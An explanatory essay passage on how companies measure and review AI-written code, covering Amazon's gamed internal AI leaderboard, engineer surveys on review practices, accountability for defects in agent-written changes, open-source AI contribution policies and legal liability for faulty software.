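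Amazon had a dashboard called KiroRank that ranked employees by their activity on Kiro, and some set agents to work on pointless tasks to move up the rankings. Amazon closed the dashboard in mid-2026. Treadwell told staff, "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI", according to The Decoder's *Amazon kills internal AI leaderboard after employees gamed it with pointless tasks*.

Amazon said employees had built the dashboard as an experiment and that it was never an official tool. The company also said it neither required teams to use AI nor tracked individual use as a performance metric, according to Tech Newsday's *Amazon shuts down internal AI leaderboard*. But an employee told 404 Media that they cheated after management said they weren't using AI enough. Mediaweek adds that this criticism came in a performance review. The account shows how a manager can turn an unofficial measure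 into a target, though it doesn't prove that Amazon had a formal policy.

Amazon now tracks "normalized deployments", a measure of how regularly engineers use AI to write useful code. This should be harder to inflate than a token count, but it still gives engineers a reason to ship more changes, which a person or an automated system has to approve.

In October 2026, Amazon published a more cautious memo to its engineers. The memo, presented in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026), calls measures such as token use, code changes and reviews "deeply flawed" and warns against treating them as targets. Under the memo, engineers who find that AI doesn't help their work should document why and tell their manager.

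The memo nevertheless says that these measures correlate well with results, and that people who don't adopt AI or increase their output are falling behind. It advises managers to find out why some teams use AI so little and whether the heaviest users deliver more. Tilo points out that the memo doesn't say whether the numbers count in formal performance reviews or promotions.

The correlation is weaker evidence than it seems. Strong teams may have adopted AI sooner, and if results include the number of code changes, agents raise that number directly. Counting reviews is particularly risky because an engineer who approves 20 changes without reading them scores higher than one who spends the afternoon finding a serious fault in a single change.

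### What engineers say about review

A 2026 survey by LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, suggests that few organizations have settled how to review AI-written code. It questioned 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, 325 of whom completed it. Kerner (2026), in *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders*, reports these answers among others:

| What respondents said | Share |
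|---|---|
| Their organization relies on agents to review code those agents wrote | 47% |
| Developers manually review most or all AI-generated code before it merges | 82% |
| They understand the intent of AI-generated code but not every detail | 58% |
| Reviewers regularly have enough context to judge a change's architectural impact and blast radius | 18% |
| Reviewers don't consistently know which changes need closer scrutiny | 68% |
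| Their organization has clear, consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-generated code | 14% |

If the same people answered both questions, at least 29% of all respondents must have reported both that agents review their own work and that people review most or all of that work. The 47% figure therefore doesn't mean that nearly half of organizations have dropped human review. It also doesn't show how often an agent's review counts as an approval.

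CodeRabbit, which sells an AI reviewer, sponsored the survey. It benefits if companies worry about agents checking their own work, or about a shortage of reviewers, which 45% of respondents named as their biggest bottleneck. The respondents may not be typical, and several could work for the same company. The results are better evidence that these problems are common than of their exact rates.

Developers also reported more review work in a separate survey by BairesDev, a software outsourcing company, where 67% said they spent more time reviewing AI-generated code than a year earlier. BairesDev has its own commercial interests, but its main business isn't selling code review tools.

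About 30% of LeadDev's respondents said their organizations track token use, but only 22% said they track defects that reach production. An organization that tracks only token use can see whether people follow a mandate, but not whether the extra code causes more failures.

Survey respondents also answered a question about who is accountable when one agent writes a change, another reviews it and an automated system merges it. Of those respondents, 48% chose the person who requested the change and 14% chose the person who approved it. These are views about responsibility at work, which the law may assign differently.

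### Who does the extra checking

Suppose a team has two senior engineers and eight junior or mid-level ones. The eight each submit five AI-assisted changes a week, and each change takes a senior engineer 15 minutes to check. Under the sign-off rule that Amazon denies having, each senior would spend five hours a week checking changes. If agents then doubled the number of changes, each senior would spend ten hours. The eight would look twice as productive, and the seniors would have less time for work credited to them.

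Requiring a second review only for changes to critical systems would take much less time. If one in ten of the 80 weekly changes affected such a system, the rule would add eight reviews a week, or about two hours of work in total across the team. Those reviews might take longer than 15 minutes each, but the team would have time for them.

One advantage of requiring senior engineers to sign off is that they are more likely to know about past failures and out-of-date documentation. But the author's seniority is a poor guide to the risk of a particular change. The reported rule would have required sign-off for a junior engineer's typo fix, but not for a senior engineer's AI-assisted change to the checkout. Risk tiers avoid this problem because they are based on what the change could break.

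The rule would also conflict with a usage target. Engineers would want their AI use to count towards the target, but they would have a reason not to mention it on a pull request they wanted to merge quickly. A company could look for missing labels by comparing its usage records with its pull requests.

Job cuts make the shortage of reviewers worse. Amazon cut about 30,000 corporate jobs between October 2025 and January 2026. PC Gamer's *Amazon owns up to needing more human oversight over AI code* objected that sign-off would add work for a much smaller workforce. Several engineers told the Financial Times that the cuts had left their teams with more urgent incidents each day. Amazon disputes that the cuts caused more outages.

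Sign-off might be unreliable even with enough senior engineers to do it. Amazon's top security engineer has argued that human approval breaks down under repetition because people are inconsistent (Hembree, 2026, *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing*). An engineer who signs off 40 changes a week would be doing that kind of repetitive work.

The team that builds Kiro gives more scrutiny to decisions that are harder to undo. Its head of engineering, Kathy Kam, says in *One engineer, 50 agents* (Doerrfeld, 2026) that one engineer may have up to 50 agents running at once. The team moves quickly on optional extensions to Kiro, which it can easily withdraw, but takes more care over how Kiro handles memory, because customers will come to rely on it. This focuses senior engineers' attention on a few design decisions before agents write the code. The code still needs checking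 afterwards, since an agent can implement a good design badly.

CodeRabbit's chief executive, Harjot Gill, told Kerner that the company ships most of its low-risk changes without human review but tracks the defects each engineer introduces. If engineers ship risky changes without asking for a review, a person must review their work until their record improves. This policy gives engineers a reason to check an agent's work before submitting it, though it could also discourage them from taking on difficult changes or reporting their own defects.

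## Who answers for defects in merged agent code

CodeRabbit's practice of tracking each engineer's defects assumes that an engineer is responsible for every defect. When an agent writes a change and an AI reviewer approves it, people may disagree about who is responsible for a defect in it, partly because "responsible" has several meanings. One person may have to fix the defect, another may deserve discipline for it, and the company usually compensates customers harmed by it.

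Suppose a subscription company wants to let customers upgrade partway through a month. An engineer on the sales tools team asks an agent to write the change. The agent's code doesn't credit customers for the unused part of their old plan. The head of engineering wrote a policy that lets an AI reviewer approve any change under 50 lines, and the reviewer approves this one. A release engineer merges it with the rest of the day's approved changes. The payments team owns the billing code, but the policy doesn't require its approval for small changes, so nobody reads this one. Over ten days, the company overcharges 2,000 customers by $12 each, or $24,000 in total.

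### Who has to fix it

Someone has to stop the faulty charges, correct the code and work out which customers to refund, without waiting to settle who is to blame. The payments team is the best choice because it knows the billing system and will still be maintaining it next year. The engineer who requested the change knows what it was supposed to do, but may be asleep or on another team when the complaints arrive.

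Reviewers seem to care who will answer for a change even before it merges. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, surveyed 239 practitioners, who said their willingness to review an AI-written change depended partly on whether an identifiable person would own it afterwards. According to *Plausible Is Not Enough*, which draws on the same survey, 29.3% gave unclear ownership as a reason to pause the review of an AI-written change, compared with 14.6% for a human-written one. These answers may not match what reviewers do in practice.

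### Who can be blamed inside the company

There are at least five candidates for discipline, and each has a reasonable defence:

| Candidate | Reason to hold them responsible | Their defence in the billing example |
|---|---|---|
| Requester | Started the change and knew its purpose | Doesn't know the billing system, and the policy accepted an AI review |
| Approver | Had the last chance to stop the change | Is software, so discipline means nothing to it |
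| Merging engineer | Could have held the change back | Had the job of merging approved changes, not reading them |
| Code owner | Knows the billing system best | Never saw the change |
| Policy's author | Decided that nobody had to read such changes | Knew nothing about this particular one |

The requester was the most popular choice in LeadDev's survey. Palo Alto Networks' *AI Wrote the Code…So Now Who's Accountable?* similarly argues that the engineer who leads the agents is ultimately responsible for the code that ships. Holding requesters responsible gives them a reason to start only as many changes as they can look after. But it can also punish them for relying on a check that the company told them to rely on.

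Making the approver responsible works only if the approver is a person, and even a person may have relied on software. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) describes a developer who approves a change because they trust an AI reviewer's confident but incorrect security report. It calls this a "problem of many hands", in which so many parties contributed to a failure that it is hard to say who is at fault. It recommends leaving the final merge decision to human reviewers. This guarantees that a person is recorded as the approver, but not that they checked the code independently.

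The policy's author is easy to overlook because they made their decision months before the error. In this example, the author is the head of engineering, who alone decided that billing changes could merge unread. If the company praises the head of engineering for faster releases and blames engineers for the resulting defects, nobody has much reason to tighten the policy. Any policy will let some errors through, so it would be unfair to discipline the author for a single one. It is fairer to judge the author on whether they excluded obviously sensitive code, had someone check a sample of the approvals and acted on the results. The head of engineering fails the first criterion, because a 50-line limit does not exclude small changes that affect what customers pay.

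Replacing a colleague with an AI reviewer also changes how engineers think about responsibility. In interviews for *Engagement in Code Review* (2025), engineers said a team shares responsibility for code quality when colleagues review each other's work. With an AI reviewer, they described a more individual responsibility to their own professional standards. *Quo Vadis, Code Review?* (2025) observes that developers remain formally accountable while it becomes less clear who has the authority to judge the code. The sales tools engineer might feel fully responsible for the billing change but have no colleague to ask about it.

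### Blame without the means to check

Elish (2016), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, named the risk of blaming whoever is closest to an automated system when it fails. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a person with limited control over the system absorbs the blame, which protects the system's reputation. Elish developed the idea from accidents involving complex automated systems and the press coverage of those accidents.

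The release engineer in the billing example fits this description well. Their name is on the merge, so an investigator reading the log would find them first, but they had no instructions to read the code and probably no time to do so. The requester fits it less well, because they could have asked the agent to show what a customer would pay after an upgrade.

Elish's argument is practical as well as moral, because punishing someone for an error they couldn't have found doesn't help them find the next one. The threat of discipline doesn't give engineers more time to read code, and it can encourage them to approve everything quickly and keep quiet about mistakes.

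Supporters of strict ownership reply that engineers can do a lot to limit defects without reading every line. The requester could have tested one upgrade with made-up customer data, or set an alert for any jump in the average bill. If the alert had gone off after a day, about 200 customers would have been overcharged instead of 2,000. An engineer who expects to deal with the complaints has a reason to set that alert. This is the best argument for rules such as Anthropic's, under which whoever merges a change owns it, and for Intercom's expectation that engineers watch their changes go live.

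Both arguments are persuasive, and they mostly concern different people. Ownership gives the requester a reason to test and monitor, if the company gives them access to billing data, time to look at it and the power to undo the change. It helps little when a release engineer merges hundreds of other people's changes. A company could therefore make requesters responsible for specific tasks, such as testing an upgrade and watching the first day's bills, and discipline them for skipping those tasks rather than for any defect that appears later.

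Amazon attributed its December 2025 outage to user error, and it can be hard to tell whether such an explanation is fair or makes the engineer a crumple zone. Even if the engineer's permissions were too broad, someone else may have set them, and the controls Amazon added afterwards suggest that it didn't consider the engineer's mistake the whole problem.

Employment law sets some limits on discipline. In the UK, an employer needs a fair reason to dismiss someone who has unfair-dismissal protection, and it must act reasonably. It would struggle to show this if the employee had followed the company's own policy. Most American employees have no such general protection, because their employers can usually dismiss them for any reason that isn't illegal.

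### Open-source projects that require a person to vouch for the code

Open-source projects can't discipline contributors as an employer would, so many require a person to vouch for each contribution before anyone reviews it. Linux kernel contributors, for example, add a "Signed-off-by" line with their name to certify the Developer Certificate of Origin, a statement that they have the right to submit the code under the project's licence. The kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* forbids AI agents to add this line, because only humans can legally make the certification. The person who signs must review all the AI-generated code and take "full responsibility for the contribution".

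The rule came out of a 2025 meeting of kernel maintainers and shipped with Linux 7.0, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026). At first it also asked contributors to disclose AI use in an "Assisted-by" tag naming the model. In July 2026, the kernel developer Christian Brauner proposed shortening the tag to "LLM" because naming models gave their makers free advertising. Corbet (2026), in *coding-assistants*, reported the proposal and noted that at least one maintainer was removing the tags before accepting patches. The September version of the Linux kernel document used the shorter tag.

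By October, developers were ready to drop the tag. Only about 10% of the 18,533 changes in a forthcoming version carried it, although developers believed AI use was much more common, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026). Some contributors didn't know about the rule, and others ignored it. The tag was gone from the document by early November, but the sign-off rule remained.

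The kernel project therefore no longer asks contributors whether AI helped, but it still asks who will answer for the result. This makes sense if the aim is to have someone who can respond to questions and fix bugs, since that person's duties are the same whatever tool they used. However, not recording AI use makes it harder to study whether AI-assisted changes cause more trouble. Contributors can also add the sign-off without having read the code, as they could with the tag.

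The Linux kernel project also accepts AI code reviews. Posch (2026) reports in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* that developers run several models on each patch to filter out false findings. Maintainers can consider these reviews when making a decision, but a human still has to sign off.

LLVM's rule is stricter about agents acting alone. Its *Add human-in-the-loop policy for tool-assisted contributions* requires every contribution to have a human author who attests to its value. LLVM also bans agents that act in its online spaces without human approval, and AI reviewers that post comments nobody has checked. The one exception is a bot that the project's council individually approved to maintain a set of build files. If a contributor can't justify a change that breaks the policy, maintainers can ask moderators to lock the discussion. The billing change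 would have broken the authorship requirement, because the requester never read it.

These two projects are stricter than many others. Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, found AI policies in 245 of the 2,000 most popular active repositories on GitHub, about 12%. They added policies from 36 well-known projects and organizations and classified all 281 by hand. Of these, 43.4% make the human contributor accountable, and the rest don't address accountability. A larger share, 67.3%, requires contributors to take steps such as understanding, reviewing or testing the code.

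A policy may not mention accountability because people take it for granted. Vague wording is a more practical problem. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (2026), an earlier study of 118 policies, found that some require disclosure only when AI use is "significant" or "meaningful", without defining either word. A contributor who rewrote half of an agent's output could decide in good faith that such a rule does or doesn't require disclosure.

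Disclosure also doesn't show that anyone understands the code. Robles and German (2026) make this point in *You can contribute if you*, a study of 209 projects, and suggest that projects ask for stronger evidence that a contributor owns the work. They found 42 projects that ban AI contributions, 15 of which gave the Developer Certificate of Origin or a similar certification as a reason. Some projects argue that nobody can honestly certify code without knowing what material the model learned it from. The kernel allows AI-assisted code under the same certificate, as long as a person accepts the risk of signing.

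The certificate covers the right to submit the code, not whether the code works, and the kernel's licence disclaims warranties and liability as far as the law allows. "Full responsibility" therefore usually means fixing the bug and facing the maintainers' displeasure. If the billing error had come from an open-source library, the contributor might have had to fix it or lose the maintainers' trust, but the subscription company would still owe its customers their money.

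### What the company owes its customers

Under ordinary contract law in the US and the UK, the company owes the overcharged customers the difference, because it agreed a price and took more. The customers don't have to find out who approved the change or prove that anyone was careless. They could also reclaim the money as a mistaken payment, a claim lawyers call restitution.

Further losses are harder to recover. If the extra $12 pushed a customer into overdraft and the bank charged $35, the company might owe the $35 as well, but only if such a loss was foreseeable when the customer signed up. Courts in both countries trace this limit to *Hadley v Baxendale*, an English case from 1854. The company's terms may restrict its liability further, although unfair terms don't bind consumers in the UK.

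A company is unlikely to avoid liability by blaming its software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian small-claims tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and ordered the airline to pay a passenger about C$800 because the chatbot had given wrong information about fares. The decision doesn't bind courts in other countries and didn't concern code review, but an AI reviewer, like a chatbot, has no legal personality and no money to pay damages.

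*Quoine v B2C2* (2020), from Singapore's Court of Appeal, is a closer case on software errors. A cryptocurrency exchange failed to update some of its systems, and its platform then carried out trades at about 250 times the market price. The exchange reversed the trades, and the court held that the reversal broke its contract with the trader. To decide whether the trader had knowingly exploited a mistake, the court looked at what the programmer of the trading software knew when writing it. It could do so because the software followed fixed rules that a person had written. If an agent had written the software and nobody had read it, a court would have to look for that knowledge elsewhere, perhaps in the instructions to the agent.

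The engineers are unlikely to have to pay the customers, because the customers' contracts are with the company and employers in both countries are generally liable for their employees' negligence at work. An English employer can in principle recover its loss from a careless employee, as the House of Lords held in *Lister v Romford Ice* (1957), but employers rarely try.

### When faulty code injures someone

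Who approved a change matters more in a negligence claim, where the injured person has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care. The overcharged customers would have trouble bringing one, because courts in the US and the UK generally don't allow negligence claims for purely financial loss.

Suppose instead that the company makes software for home heating systems, and an agent's error lets a customer's pipes freeze and flood the house. The customer could argue that a careful company would have had a person read the change. An American court might weigh the burden of that review against the harm it could be expected to prevent. Under Judge Learned Hand's formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a defendant is negligent for failing to take a precaution if its burden is less than the probability of harm multiplied by the loss.

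That is nearly the same calculation as p·d·L in the section on models. A company that worked out that a $50 review was worth $1,050 for its riskiest changes, and skipped the review anyway, would give a customer the argument that it was careless. If the calculation favoured skipping the review, it would be some evidence of care, provided the company had counted customers' losses as well as its own. But courts seldom put numbers into Hand's formula, and English courts weigh similar considerations without treating them as a formula.

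Following common practice would not necessarily protect a company from liability. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Learned Hand's court held tugboat owners liable for not carrying working radios, even though most of the industry didn't carry them either. The same reasoning could apply to a company that automatically approves risky changes because its competitors do. No American or British court appears to have decided whether relying on an AI reviewer's approval is reasonable care.

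The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for defects regardless of fault, so a customer harmed by defective software may not need to prove carelessness. *EU Product Liability Directive Reform* (Pliauskaite, 2024) lists stand-alone software, software as a service and AI systems among the products covered. Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt. The directive applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, so no court has yet applied its new rules.

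The directive wouldn't help the overcharged customers because it doesn't cover financial loss alone. It covers death, injury, property damage, and the loss or corruption of data that people don't use for professional purposes. A business with a flooded office couldn't use it either, because only natural persons can claim under Article 5, as reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495*.

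In the flooded house example, the basic question is whether the software was as safe as people are entitled to expect, and the manufacturer's approval process would hardly affect the answer. If the software was less safe than that, careful review by ten people wouldn't be a defence. The manufacturer also can't avoid liability by arguing that a later update introduced the defect, if it still controlled the updates.

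Records could also matter in product liability cases. HLC's *EU Member States implement Product Liability Directive* describes new rules on access to evidence and on presumptions that a product was defective or caused the damage. If a company doesn't disclose relevant evidence when a court orders it to, the court is to presume that the product was defective. A company that can't reconstruct who decided what, as happened at Bashi AI, would be poorly prepared for such an order.

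The AI vendor might also be liable, but this is unsettled. The manufacturer of a defective component can share liability with the manufacturer of the finished product. But a coding agent supplies source code, and the directive's recitals exclude "the mere source code of software" from what counts as a product. The heating company could argue that the agent itself was a defective product, but the directive gives a claim to the injured person, not to a business that had to fix its own code.

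Rules will also vary by country for a while. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and in January HLC found their progress uneven. Northern Ireland has the same deadline, according to CMS's *Transposition Time*. The rest of the UK keeps the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which doesn't clearly cover software sold without a physical product.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, also from 2024, deals with security instead of compensation. It requires makers of products with digital elements to assess security risks, test and review their products regularly, and fix vulnerabilities, but it doesn't require a human reviewer. As adopted, it required manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities from 11 September 2026, with a first warning due within 24 hours, and set most of its other duties to begin in December 2027. Fines can reach €15 million or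 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Act wouldn't apply to the billing error, which isn't a security flaw. But if an agent's change left the heating system open to hackers, a breach of the Act's requirements might help an injured customer show that the product was defective.

### Recovering the money from the AI vendor or an insurer

The subscription company might try to recover its $24,000 from the vendor of the coding agent or the AI reviewer. Refunding an overcharge only returns money the company was never entitled to, but it also has to pay to investigate the error, answer complaints and cover any overdraft fees. Suppose these expenses total $30,000.

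The vendor's contract will probably limit what a company can recover from the vendor for a defect. AI developers' standard business terms, including those OpenAI and Anthropic used in 2025, typically provide the output "as is", without a promise that it is correct. They also cap the vendor's liability, often at what the customer paid over the previous year. Under such a cap, a company that paid $10,000 for its agents in that year could recover at most $10,000, and only if it showed that the vendor had broken some promise.

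Vendors commonly promise to defend business customers against claims that the output infringes someone's copyright or other intellectual property. This promise, called an indemnity, might help if an agent had copied a competitor's billing code, but it doesn't cover defects in original code.

English courts can refuse to enforce an unreasonable exclusion of liability in a vendor's standard terms, and American courts sometimes refuse in extreme cases, such as gross negligence. A court might be reluctant to help a company that had ignored the vendor's advice and turned on automatic approval for billing changes. A large customer may do better by negotiating its own terms before anything goes wrong.

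Insurance coverage is also becoming less certain. Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. Those policies mainly cover injury and property damage, so the exclusions matter more for a defect that floods a house than for one that causes a billing error. Companies usually buy errors and omissions insurance to cover financial losses caused by faulty work. The insurer W.R. Berkley has drafted a much broader exclusion for that type of policy, which would exclude claims arising from almost any use of AI.

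It is unclear how such an exclusion would apply to agent-written code, and no court appears to have ruled on it. The program that overcharged the customers had no AI running in it, so the company could argue that the loss came from an ordinary billing error. The insurer could argue that the loss came from using an agent to write the code and another AI to approve it. If a court accepted the insurer's argument, the policy of a company whose agents write 90% of its code could exclude most claims about its software.
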